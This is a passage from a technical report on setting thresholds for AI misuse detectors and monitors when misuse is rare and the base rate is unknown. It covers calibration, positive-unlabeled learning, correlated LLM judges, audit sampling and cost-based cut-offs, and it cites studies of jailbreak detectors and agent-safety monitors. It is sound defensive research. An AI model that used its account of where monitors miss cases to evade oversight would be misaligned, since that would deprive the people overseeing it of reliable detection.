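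Suppose the developer sets a at 0.1% on a service with 10 million conversations a day, which gives 10,000 alarms a day. If the base rate is 0.02%, there are 2,000 cases of misuse a day. At a recall of 90%, 1,800 alarms are real and 8,200 are false, for an FPR of 0.082%. The threshold is a little stricter than the developer intended, which does little harm. If the base rate is 0.2%, there are 20,000 cases, twice the number of alarms, so recall cannot exceed 50%. Even a detector that scored every case of misuse above every harmless conversation would raise no false alarms but miss 10,000 cases a day.

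Hidden misuse can therefore greatly reduce recall, but it barely raises the FPR. In the second case, the FPR would be only 0.1002% even if the detector flagged no misuse at all.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proves a version of this for the conformal rule. If the calibration set contains n₀ clean items and n₁ unnoticed outliers, the FPR is at most α − (n₁ ÷ (n₀ + 1)) × (R − α), where R is the average share of those outliers that score above the threshold. Apart from the added 1, this bound is a rearrangement of the formula above.

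### Cleaning the calibration set

Deleting the highest-scoring conversations from the calibration set removes likely misuse, but it can set the threshold too low because some of those conversations are harmless. Suppose 10,000 logged conversations include 20 cases of misuse. Without any deletion, a threshold with a flag rate of 0.1% flags the top ten conversations, so it catches at most half of the misuse. Now suppose the top 20 conversations are 12 cases of misuse and 8 harmless ones. If the developer deletes all 20 and resets the threshold at the same flag rate, nine of the remaining 9,980 can score above it. If those nine are harmless, the new threshold flags 17 of the 9,980 harmless conversations in the original logs, an FPR of 0.17%.

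If an expert reads the 20 conversations first, the developer can delete just the 12 real cases. The eight harmless ones stay in the set and keep the threshold higher than if all 20 were deleted. The FPR is then about 0.09%, and recall is 60%, above the old limit of 50%.

Bashari and colleagues tested both approaches on six image data sets with a target FPR of 1%. They mixed known outliers into the calibration data. "50 labels" means they looked up the true labels of the 50 highest-scoring items and removed only the outliers among them.

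| Hidden outliers | FPR, no cleaning | FPR, blind deletion | FPR, 50 labels | Recall gain, 50 labels | Recall gain, perfect cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 52% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 79% | 96% |

The gains are relative to the recall without cleaning. Labelling 50 randomly chosen items instead, and calibrating only on the clean ones, gave a recall of zero, because 50 items are too few for a 1% target.

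The proof covers only labeling budgets up to α × (n + 1), or ten labels in the example above. In one test, larger budgets still kept the FPR within the target. The method also depends on the detector ranking hidden misuse near the top, because an expert who reads only the top 50 will never see misuse that scores like ordinary traffic.

### Learning from confirmed cases and unlabeled logs

A developer can estimate the false positive rate from a clean calibration set, but needs examples of misuse to estimate recall. Positive-unlabeled learning is a family of methods for data in which some positives (here, cases of misuse) have labels and everything else may be positive or negative.

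The standard method comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. Let c be the share of all misuse that carries a label. The developer trains a classifier to tell labeled cases from the rest of the log, as if everything unlabeled were harmless. Its output, g(x), estimates the probability that a conversation with features x carries a label. If every case of misuse has the same chance c of being labeled, then

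P(misuse | x) = g(x) ÷ c

The developer estimates c by averaging g(x) over labeled cases held out from training, then divides the labeled share of the log by c to get the base rate. Elkan and Noto simulated 500 positives and 1,000 negatives, with a fifth of the positives labeled. From only 20 held-out cases, they estimated c as 0.193, against a true value of 0.2.

If its assumption held, this method would solve most of the threshold problem. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the order of the scores, so the developer could rank conversations by g(x) directly. Recall on held-out labeled cases would be an unbiased estimate of recall on all misuse. The developer could then calculate the FPR from recall, the base rate and the flag rate, using the formula at the start of this section.

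The method assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of all misuse, which Elkan and Noto call "selected completely at random". This assumption fails when an older detector found the labelled cases. In an earlier example, the old detector caught 60 of a day's 100 cases. Suppose those 60 look unmistakably like misuse, and the old detector catches every conversation of that kind. Then g(x) is close to 1 for all of them, the estimate of c is close to 1, and the estimated base rate is 60 cases a day, which leaves out the 40 missed cases. If instead half of the conversations that look like those 60 are harmless, g(x) averages 0.5 and the estimate is 120 cases a day. Neither estimate depends on how many cases the old detector missed.

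Random selection alone does not make the estimate accurate. Since g(x) equals c × P(misuse | x), its average over labeled cases equals c only if P(misuse | x) is 1 for all of them. Elkan and Noto set it to 1 because labeled cases are known positives. But a harmless conversation can have the same features as a confirmed case, and then the method underestimates c and overestimates the base rate.

### When the labeled cases are the easy ones

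*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes labeling with a propensity score, the probability that a positive item with given features gets a label. In one pattern it discusses, positives that resemble negatives get labels less often, as when doctors miss diseases with few symptoms. Labels from an old misuse detector fit this pattern well.

If the developer knows the propensity scores, it can correct for them by weighting. Suppose an old detector catches 90% of blunt requests for malware and 10% of requests disguised as coursework, and the log holds 90 confirmed cases of the first kind and 10 of the second. Weighting each case by one over its propensity gives 100 of each, the true numbers. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) builds such weights into training, and *PUe* (2026) does the same for neural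 networks with normalized weights. But the 90% and 10% are the old detector's recall on each kind of misuse, which is what the developer was trying to find out. Weighting also cannot recover misuse of a kind the old detector never catches, because there are no cases to weight.

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) shows that learning is possible even when the labeled positives look nothing like the current ones. Its methods need one unlabeled data set from the same period as the labeled positives and another from the present, and the negatives must follow the same distribution in both. A developer could then learn from the old logs what harmless traffic looks like and search the new logs for whatever does not fit. But harmless traffic changes too. If users start asking for help with a new programming tool, this approach would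 count their conversations toward misuse.

Storing confirmed cases separately can cause a smaller problem. If developers move the 60 confirmed cases into another file, only 40 remain in the log, and a method that treats the log as a sample of all traffic will start from the wrong base rate. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) analyses this bias and removes it by adding the labelled cases back to the unlabelled set.

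Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, measured how well standard methods work when a detector has chosen the labeled examples. They made safe behavior the positive class, reversing the usual roles. For each of four combinations of benchmark and monitor, they had 40 runs of an AI agent that the monitor had passed and someone had verified as safe. The task was to find the false alarms, which were 239 safe runs among the 510 that the monitors had flagged. The methods therefore had to learn from safe runs that the monitor had classified correctly to find ones it had misclassified.

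A reviewer who picked 27 of the 510 alarms at random would find about 13 false ones. Choosing the 27 by the monitors' own scores found 12, and eight existing positive-unlabeled methods found between 11 and 17. Yan and colleagues' method found 22.7 on average over three training runs. It shifts the verified examples toward the boundary between flagged and unflagged runs and avoids treating every alarm as a clear negative. Its AUROC was still only 0.62, so the ranking as a whole remained weak. With more verified examples, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision at every level of recall, rose from 0.59 with 10 examples per setting to 0.66 with 80.

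### Why logs alone cannot reveal the base rate

Even with unlimited logs and a perfectly representative set of confirmed cases, a developer could not calculate the base rate of misuse without a further assumption. Suppose that 100 conversations in 10 million ask for working exploits and look exactly like the confirmed cases. The logs would be identical whether all 100 came from criminals, or 10 came from criminals and 90 from contracted penetration testers.

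*Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives the general argument. Write the distribution of all traffic as a mixture of misuse M and harmless traffic H:

traffic = p × M + (1 − p) × H

Now take any amount δ smaller than p, move that much of M out of the first term, and call it harmless:

traffic = (p − δ) × M + (1 − p + δ) × H′

where H′ = ((1 − p) × H + δ × M) ÷ (1 − p + δ). Both equations describe the same traffic. Since nobody has labeled the harmless class separately, no amount of data can rule out H′. The logs provide only an upper limit, the largest share of M that fits inside the traffic.

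To get a single answer, researchers usually assume irreducibility, the condition that the harmless distribution does not contain a share of M. In practice, this means no group of harmless users behaves just as the misusers do. Dual-use requests break this assumption. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes that even when the assumption holds, estimates can converge arbitrarily slowly in the worst case. The upper limit also covers only misuse that resembles the confirmed cases, so the true base rate can be higher if there are other kinds.

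### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Weak supervision replaces missing expert labels with several error-prone ones that are easier to produce. In *Snorkel* (2017), a widely used system of this kind, the developer writes labeling functions, such as keyword rules or database lookups, that each label an item or abstain. A label model then estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree, and combines their labels into a probability for each item. Those probabilities become training labels for the final classifier. Dawid and Skene published an earlier form of the idea in 1979, a method for estimating the error rates of several observers when nobody knows the true answers.

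Suppose a keyword rule A, a language model B and user reports C each label the same items as misuse or harmless. Suppose also that half of the items are misuse, that each labeler is as accurate on misuse as on harmless items, and that the labelers' errors are independent. Let b be a labeler's accuracy minus its error rate, so 90% accuracy gives b = 0.8. For any two labelers, the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate equals the product of their b values.

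Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then b² for A is 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64, so b is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%. The same steps, which use no true labels, give 80% for B and 70% for C.

The accuracies determine how much each vote counts. If A votes for misuse and the others vote harmless, the odds of misuse are 9 × ¼ × 3/7, or 0.96 to 1, a probability of 49%. A majority vote would label the same item harmless. If all three vote for misuse, the odds are 84 to 1, a probability of 98.8%.

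These odds assume that half the items are misuse. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, three votes for misuse from the same labelers would give a probability of misuse below 0.1%. Label models therefore need an accurate base rate. *Binary Classification with Positive Labeling Sources* (2022) assumes it is known, which it describes as the convention in weak supervision, but a developer screening for misuse does not know it.

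### Why agreement misleads when misuse is rare

If labelers A, B and C called every conversation harmless, they would always agree, so the calculation would give each an accuracy of 100%. At a misuse base rate of 1 in 100,000, that estimate would be almost correct, because their true accuracy would be 99.999%, but their recall would be zero.

A better label model estimates each labeler's recall and FPR separately, as Dawid and Skene's does, but it still assumes that the labelers' errors are independent. Suppose three labelers, each with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%, label 10 million conversations that include 100 cases of misuse. If their errors are independent, all three flag about 73 of the misuse cases and almost certainly no harmless conversations, so unanimous flags would nearly always be correct.

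Now suppose that a tenth of each labeler's 10,000 or so false alarms are shared, perhaps because all three labelers mistake the same security research for an attack. All three then flag about 1,073 conversations, of which 73 are misuse, a precision of 7%. A model that assumes the labelers err independently can fit this many unanimous flags only by treating them as misuse. It estimates that there are about 1,100 cases of misuse, when there are 100, and that each labeler's recall is 99%, when it is 90%. It also assigns a probability of nearly 1 that each unanimous flag is correct.

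The votes alone would not reveal the mistake. Three labelers produce eight possible vote patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: the base rate, three recalls and three FPRs. It can therefore match the data exactly even though its main assumption is false. An expert who read 20 of the unanimously flagged conversations would notice the problem, because only one or two would be misuse. *Adversarial Label Learning* (2018) warns of the same danger and trains classifiers against the worst-case labels consistent with the weak sources.

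Methods designed for unequal classes can fail here too. *A Benchmark Generative Probabilistic Model for Weak Supervised Learning* (2023) proposes a label model meant to handle class imbalance better than Snorkel does. However, the model splits items into two classes at the median of an inferred score, so it would label half of a service's conversations as misuse.

### Language models make the same mistakes

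Developers increasingly use language models as the labelers, and the errors of these models are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items from each of three data sets, with 100 human labels per item. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli marked each model right or wrong on every item and measured the correlation between the errors of each pair. The average correlation was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

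9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, but nine independent voters of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. People disagree about many of the items, as they do about dual-use requests, so correlations may differ on clear-cut misuse.

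Using better or more varied models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the language models it tested repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, a different kind of automated judge.

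Label models can try to account for the dependence. Kohli reports that one called CARE, which models the correlations between judges, has cut aggregation errors by up to 25%. *JABER* (2026) jointly estimates whether an existing label is correct and whether its labelers share a persistent bias. Another approach is to make the labelers differ more. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, built panels of nine voters to find rare harmful posts in German social media, varying the language model, the training method and the set of classes that each voter handled. Their panels came first in all four parts of the competition, scoring from 54.8 to 89.6 out of 100 on macro-F1, which counts rare classes as heavily as common ones. However, they could train and compare their voters on labeled posts, which a developer with few confirmed cases of misuse lacks.

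### Tests of weak labels on rare classes

*Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favorable evidence for weak labels. It measures how many correct labels a developer would need before training on those alone matched weak supervision. Fewer than 200 were enough on four of six older benchmarks, but two harder tasks with many classes took more than 1,000. The task closest to misuse detection was finding unfair clauses in online terms of service, where over 90% of sentences belong to one class. A law student wrote the labeling rules, using 24 labeled examples to develop them. A model trained on 5,469 weakly labeled sentences and then on 200 correct labels stayed about 5% ahead of one trained on the 200 alone. Weak labels were therefore a useful addition to correct ones, though unfair clauses were thousands of times more common in that task than misuse is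 in the running example.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) let a detector label its own training data. Their data set has 3,900 jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) and 19,650 harmless prompts, spread over ten months of 2023. They trained the detector on human labels from the first month, then retrained it every week on its own labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, about as good as retraining on human labels. Self-labeling worked because most jailbreaks evolved slowly, and they note that it fails on completely new attacks.

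It also worked because jailbreaks made up 17% of the data. At an FPR of 0.1%, the harmless prompts produce about 20 wrong labels, compared with nearly 3,900 correct ones. In the running example, a detector with the same FPR would add about 10,000 wrong labels for every 90 correct ones. Retraining the detector on this mix would mostly reinforce its false alarms.

Language models asked to find harmful text can have much higher FPRs than that. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) tested several models on identifying single sentences with toxic, offensive or hateful language. Recall was often above 85% to 95%, but precision was often below 30%, and the models often flagged 60% to 70% of sentences as harmful when only 10% to 40% were. If 20% of sentences are harmful, a model with 90% recall that flags 65% of all sentences has an FPR of 59%. Newer models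 with detailed policies do better, but a labeler for rare misuse needs an FPR thousands of times lower.

### What a few expert labels add

In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) compared expert and crowdsourced labels for unsafe ads at Google, such as clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of ads. A language model first labeled a large set of ads. Krause and Chang then found pairs of similar ads that the model had labeled differently and sent them to experts. They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

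Training a 3.25-billion-parameter model on 250 to 450 expert labels instead of about 100,000 crowdsourced ones raised kappa from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. A model about half the size did no better with the expert labels than with the crowd's. The experts agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.8, while the crowd agreed with them at 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. The experts labeled only borderline ads, about 40% of which were violations, so their labels can improve a detector but cannot be used to estimate its false positive rate or recall on ordinary traffic.

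Experts can also measure a labeler's errors so that a developer can correct for them. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest uses a language model every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1% and the model has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%, the measured share is 0.19%, and about half of the apparent violations are false. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their prompts mainly for a low FPR. When the FPR is too large to ignore, they apply the Rogan–Gladen correction:

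true share = (measured share − FPR) ÷ (recall − FPR)

Here the correction gives a misuse rate of (0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%. This estimate is very sensitive to the FPR. If the developer believed the FPR was 0.05%, the estimate would be 0.16%, and at 0.15% it would be 0.04%. To establish with 95% confidence that the FPR is between 0.05% and 0.15%, experts would have to label about 15,000 randomly chosen harmless items. If misuse occurred in 1 in 100,000 conversations, they would have to label about 40 million harmless conversations to reduce the standard error of the FPR estimate to half the misuse rate.

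## Theory: choosing a threshold when recall and the base rate are uncertain

A developer can set a threshold that meets a target FPR using harmless traffic alone. Whether that threshold is good also depends on recall and the base rate, which a developer with few confirmed cases knows only roughly.

### What a few confirmed cases show about recall

Suppose a developer has 20 confirmed cases, drawn at random from all misuse on the service, and the detector catches all 20. A detector with a true recall of R catches all 20 with probability R^20, which is 5% when R is 86%. The developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, only that recall is above 86%. To claim recall above 95% with the same confidence, the developer needs 59 cases, all caught by the detector. If the detector misses one, the developer needs 93 cases.

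The Wald interval, the usual textbook choice, is the measured recall plus or minus about two standard errors. For 20 catches out of 20, it runs from 100% to 100%, which is plainly wrong. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with the Wilson interval, which works better on small samples. With 30 positives and a measured recall of 88%, the Wald interval is 76% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 72% to 95.5%. The Clopper-Pearson interval is even more cautious because it guarantees at least the stated confidence. For 20 catches out of 20, it runs from 83% to 100%.

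Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues faced this problem when they audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot, in *Beyond Simulations* (2026). They used a language model to find conversations in which users mentioned suicide or self-harm. To check it, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the model's labels, and found six such cases. The model had flagged all six, but the 95% interval for its recall runs from 54% to 100%. At that 1% rate of cases, the clinicians would have had to read about 5,900 conversations to find 59 cases, and at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, about 5.9 million.

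These limits also assume that the developer tests only one detector. If it tries ten detectors that each have a true recall of 80%, and their misses are independent, there is an 11% chance that at least one catches all 20 cases. The developer would then pick that one and wrongly conclude that its recall is above 86%.

### Auditing the traffic that the detector did not flag

A developer can also look for misses directly by reviewing unflagged conversations. Suppose reviewers read a random 1,000 of a million unflagged conversations and find no misuse. If 0.3% of the million were misuse, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none, so up to about 3,000 cases may remain. If the detector caught 100 cases, its recall could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. Reading 10,000 conversations and finding no misuse would raise the lower limit to 25%, and reading 30,000 would raise it to 50%.

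Lawyers have the same difficulty when they search millions of files for evidence and must show that they found most of the relevant ones. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample of the unretrieved files may contain nothing relevant, which makes recall look perfect, so people who evaluate their own searches have an incentive to keep the sample small. In one of Webber's examples, a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant files, and reviewers sample 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved files. True recall is 25%, but the estimate averages 31%, and about one sample in 20 puts it at 100%.

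Legal practice settled for a time on samples of about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) says this gives a margin of error of two percentage points, at 95% confidence, on the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. In a million conversations, two percentage points is 20,000 conversations, so the margin is far too wide for rare misuse. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) adds that the margin of error on recall is several times larger than these sample sizes imply, and that such a sample can reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee that the review succeeded.

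Small audits are informative when misses are common. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used word lists and a moderation model to find users who mistreated an AI assistant. An audit of 29 messages that neither detector had flagged found four misses (13.8%, with an interval of 5.5% to 30.6%), which was enough to show that the detectors were missing a lot.

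### Sampling by score band

If the detector works at all, misses are more common among conversations scored just below the threshold than among those with the lowest scores. A developer can therefore split unflagged conversations into bands by score, review a larger share of the higher bands, and weight each reviewed conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection. This is the same correction as with propensity scores, except that here the developer knows the chances because it set them.

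Suppose reviewers confirmed 100 cases among the flagged conversations and then read 3,000 of the million unflagged ones.

| Score band | Conversations | Reviewed | Misuse found | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 500 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Middle | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Bottom | 978,000 | 500 | 0 | 1,956 | 0 |

The estimate is 180 misses, for a recall of 100 ÷ 280, or 36%. If a band has N conversations, and a share f of the n reviewed ones are misuse, the standard error of its estimated misses is

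N × √((1 − n/N) × f × (1 − f) ÷ (n − 1))

This gives a standard error of about 15 for the band just below the threshold and 30 for the middle band. The combined standard error, the square root of the sum of their squares, is about 34. A 95% interval for the misses in these two bands is 180 ± 66, or 114 to 246. If the bottom band holds no misuse, recall is between 29% and 47%. A random sample of 3,000 would most likely have contained none of those 180 cases.

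The recall estimate is least certain in the bottom band. Finding no misuse in a sample of 500 conversations is still consistent with up to about 5,800 cases among the band's 978,000, which would put recall below 2%. A single case in that sample would have counted as 1,956 and cut the estimated recall from 36% to 4%. Sampling by band gives a good estimate of the misses that scored just below the threshold, but to rule out misses with very low scores, reviewers still have to read tens of thousands of low-scoring conversations.

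When misses are more common, the savings are modest. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested the method on 1.7 million news comments, of which about 6% were toxic. A simple keyword filter caught 33% of the toxic ones. The best banding method needed about half as many labels as random sampling to estimate the number of misses to within 20% of its true value, which gives an interval for recall of 28.9% to 37.9%. They recommend using bands with equal numbers of items and labeling a small pilot sample from each band to decide how to allocate the remaining labels. Using more bands did not help when toxic comments were rarer, because each band had too few labels to guide the allocation.

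*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) used a classifier to find passages about wages in notes from meetings with companies. Sampling 60 passages from each tenth of the score range cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. Better sampling may still yield too few cases. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark and to collect 100 confirmed violations in total. Reviewers struggled to find that many, and the intervals for recall were wide.

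A developer can go further and give every conversation its own chance of selection. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) proposes reviewing items more often when a model is unsure about them, and correcting for this with the same inverse weights. This can work poorly when the model confidently labels misuse as harmless. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested three methods of this kind on 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. The model gave 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%, so the methods seldom selected them. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, the methods' 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for random sampling. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without any of the 39 gave estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow.

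*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) addresses extreme selection probabilities by mixing in random sampling, and it mixes in more when the model's uncertainty scores are poor. This may not be enough for rare events, because the two methods with the lowest coverage in Wu and colleagues' test already drew half of their selection probability from random sampling.

### Correcting model labels with a small expert sample

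Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines a model's labels for all the traffic with expert labels for a small random sample. The experts' labels measure the model's average error, and the method subtracts it:

estimated share = model's share in all traffic + average of (expert label − model label) in the sample

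Suppose a model labels 1,000 of a million unflagged conversations as misuse, or 0.10%. Experts read a random 20,000, including 20 that the model had labeled as misuse. They confirm 16 of these, reject the other four, and find two cases that the model missed. The average correction is (2 − 4) ÷ 20,000, or −0.01%, so the estimate is 0.09%, or 900 cases, with a 95% interval of about 660 to 1,140. The expert labels alone would give the same estimate but a wider interval, about 480 to 1,320.

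The method helped because the model disagreed with the experts on only six conversations in the sample, compared with 18 cases of misuse. If the model had raised 100 false alarms in the same sample, the correction would have been noisier than the experts' own count. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by multiplying the model's labels by a number λ chosen from the data, with λ = 0 meaning that the method ignores the model.

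For rare misuse, the best λ is roughly the model's precision, and using it cuts the variance of the estimate by a fraction of about precision × recall. In the example, precision is 80% and recall is 89%, so the best λ would remove about 71% of the variance. For a model like the detector in the first section, with 90% recall and 0.9% precision, it would remove less than 1%. Prediction-powered inference therefore helps very little when a model's false alarms far outnumber its correct ones.

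*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines the method with sampling by band and uses a separate λ for each band. This helps when the model is more accurate on some kinds of items than on others. For misuse, the developer could trust the model more on blunt requests than on dual-use ones.

Training the model on the same expert labels used for the correction can make confidence intervals contain the true value less often than intended. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulated this and found that intervals meant to have 95% coverage had about 58% when a tenth of the items had labels, and 91% when three-tenths did. Cross-fitting fixes this by splitting the labels into parts and correcting each part with a model trained on the others. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found a similar shortfall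 when a method used the same few labels both to tune λ and to compute the estimate, and cross-fitting fixed that too.

If a developer checks an ordinary 95% confidence interval every day and stops auditing when it looks good, the interval no longer contains the true value 95% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives a method for constructing intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. On news headlines, the method needed 616 human labels to reach a set precision, compared with 742 for the best alternative. However, 55% of those headlines were misinformation, so the test does not show how many labels the method would need when misuse is rare.

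### Deriving a threshold from costs

Even a developer that knew its recall exactly at every threshold would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional catch. Decision theory gives a rule for this. Let q be the probability that a conversation is misuse, given its score. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × (cost of a false alarm), and letting it pass has an expected cost of q × (cost of a miss). Flagging is cheaper when

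q ÷ (1 − q) > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to Elkan and writes it as a probability cut-off. The detector flags a case when q exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is about 0.1%.

The base rate p enters through Bayes' theorem. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more common that score is among misuse than among harmless conversations. The odds of misuse equal the likelihood ratio times p ÷ (1 − p). Substituting this into the rule gives the cut-off for the likelihood ratio:

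likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) × (1 − p) ÷ p

With costs of 1,000 to 1 and a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the cut-off is 100. The cut-off falls to 10 if the base rate is 1 in 10,000, and rises to 1,000 if it is 1 in a million. Tenfold uncertainty about the base rate therefore makes the cut-off uncertain by a factor of ten, as would tenfold uncertainty about the costs.

Kramár and colleagues built a judgment about how rare attacks are into the threshold for their Gemini probes without stating a base rate. They chose the threshold that minimized a weighted sum of error rates on validation data. Because attacks are very rare in real traffic, they gave the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and the share of attacks missed a weight of 5. In the general formula, the false-positive rate on harmless cybersecurity questions had a weight of only 2. The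 ratio of 50 to 5 amounts to a likelihood-ratio cut-off of 10. If 1 in 100,000 prompts is an attack, that cut-off is right when a miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1 in 10,000 is an attack, it is right when a miss is about 1,000 times as bad.

To apply the rule directly, a developer also needs to know how often misuse produces each score. Twenty confirmed cases give only a rough estimate of that distribution, and the estimate is roughest for the low scores, which determine how much misuse the detector misses.

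### Adjusting probabilities for a different base rate

Some detectors output a probability instead of an arbitrary score. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 10% of the conversations to which it gives a probability of 10% are misuse. This sense of calibration is different from choosing a threshold on a calibration set. Developers usually train detectors on far more misuse than real traffic contains, so the probabilities come out much too high. The standard correction follows from Bayes' theorem:

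new odds = old odds × (new p ÷ (1 − new p)) ÷ (old p ÷ (1 − old p))

Suppose a detector trained on data that was half misuse gives a conversation a 99% probability of misuse, or odds of 99 to 1. Adjusted for a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the odds are about 0.00099 to 1, a probability of about 0.1%. If missing a case of misuse is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is odds of 0.001 to 1, so the developer should let the conversation pass. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability is about 1% and the developer should flag it.

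The correction doesn't change the ranking of conversations, so it cannot improve the ROC curve. It does show that small differences near the top of the scale matter a lot. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, original probabilities of 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% become about 0.1%, 1% and 9%. A prompted classifier that answers in whole percentages cannot distinguish between the three original values.

As *Shift Happens* (2021) explains, the formula assumes that only the amount of misuse has changed, and that misuse and harmless traffic each look the same as before. It fails if attackers disguise misuse in a new way. The original probabilities also have to be accurate, but only around the cut-offs that could matter given the costs and the plausible base rates, a point that *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes about medical classifiers. The paper also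 notes that a forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. For example, if 1 in 100,000 conversations is misuse, a detector could achieve this by giving every conversation a probability of 0.001%.

### Four responses to an unknown base rate

Suppose a developer believes that the base rate is somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and that a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. Suppose also that harmless and misuse scores are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless scores and 4 for misuse scores. The table compares four ways to set the threshold. Costs are per million conversations, and one unit is the cost of one false alarm.

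| Method | Likelihood-ratio cut-off | FPR | Recall | Cost at 1 in 1,000,000 | Cost at 1 in 100,000 | Cost at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the range | 47 | 0.15% | 85% | 1,700 | 3,000 | 16,500 |
| Worst case in the range | 10 | 0.50% | 92% | 5,100 | 5,800 | 12,700 |
| Fixed FPR of 0.1% | 78 | 0.10% | 82% | 1,200 | 2,800 | 19,100 |
| Top 500 conversations | about 180 | 0.05% | about 76% | 700 | 2,900 | 25,800 |
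| Base rate known exactly | 1,000, 100 or 10 | varies | varies | 500 | 2,800 | 12,700 |

To average over the range, the developer gives each possible base rate a probability and minimizes the expected cost. Flores and colleagues suggest spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the odds, so that the range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 gets as much weight as the range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. They use this distribution to compare classifiers and assume users will know the base rate when they set the threshold. A developer who must choose one threshold beforehand needs only the mean of the distribution, because the expected cost of any given threshold is linear in the base rate. The mean here is about 2.1 in 100,000, roughly twice the logarithmic midpoint of 1 in 100,000, because the higher base rates contribute more to the average.

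Under the worst-case rule, the developer picks the threshold whose highest possible loss is lowest. At any sensible threshold, the loss rises with the base rate, so the developer plans for the highest base rate in the range, 1 in 10,000. This limits the damage if misuse is common, but makes the loss ten times as large as necessary if the base rate is 1 in a million. The choice depends entirely on the upper end of the range. If the developer allowed for any base rate up to 100%, the chosen threshold would flag about 29% of harmless conversations.

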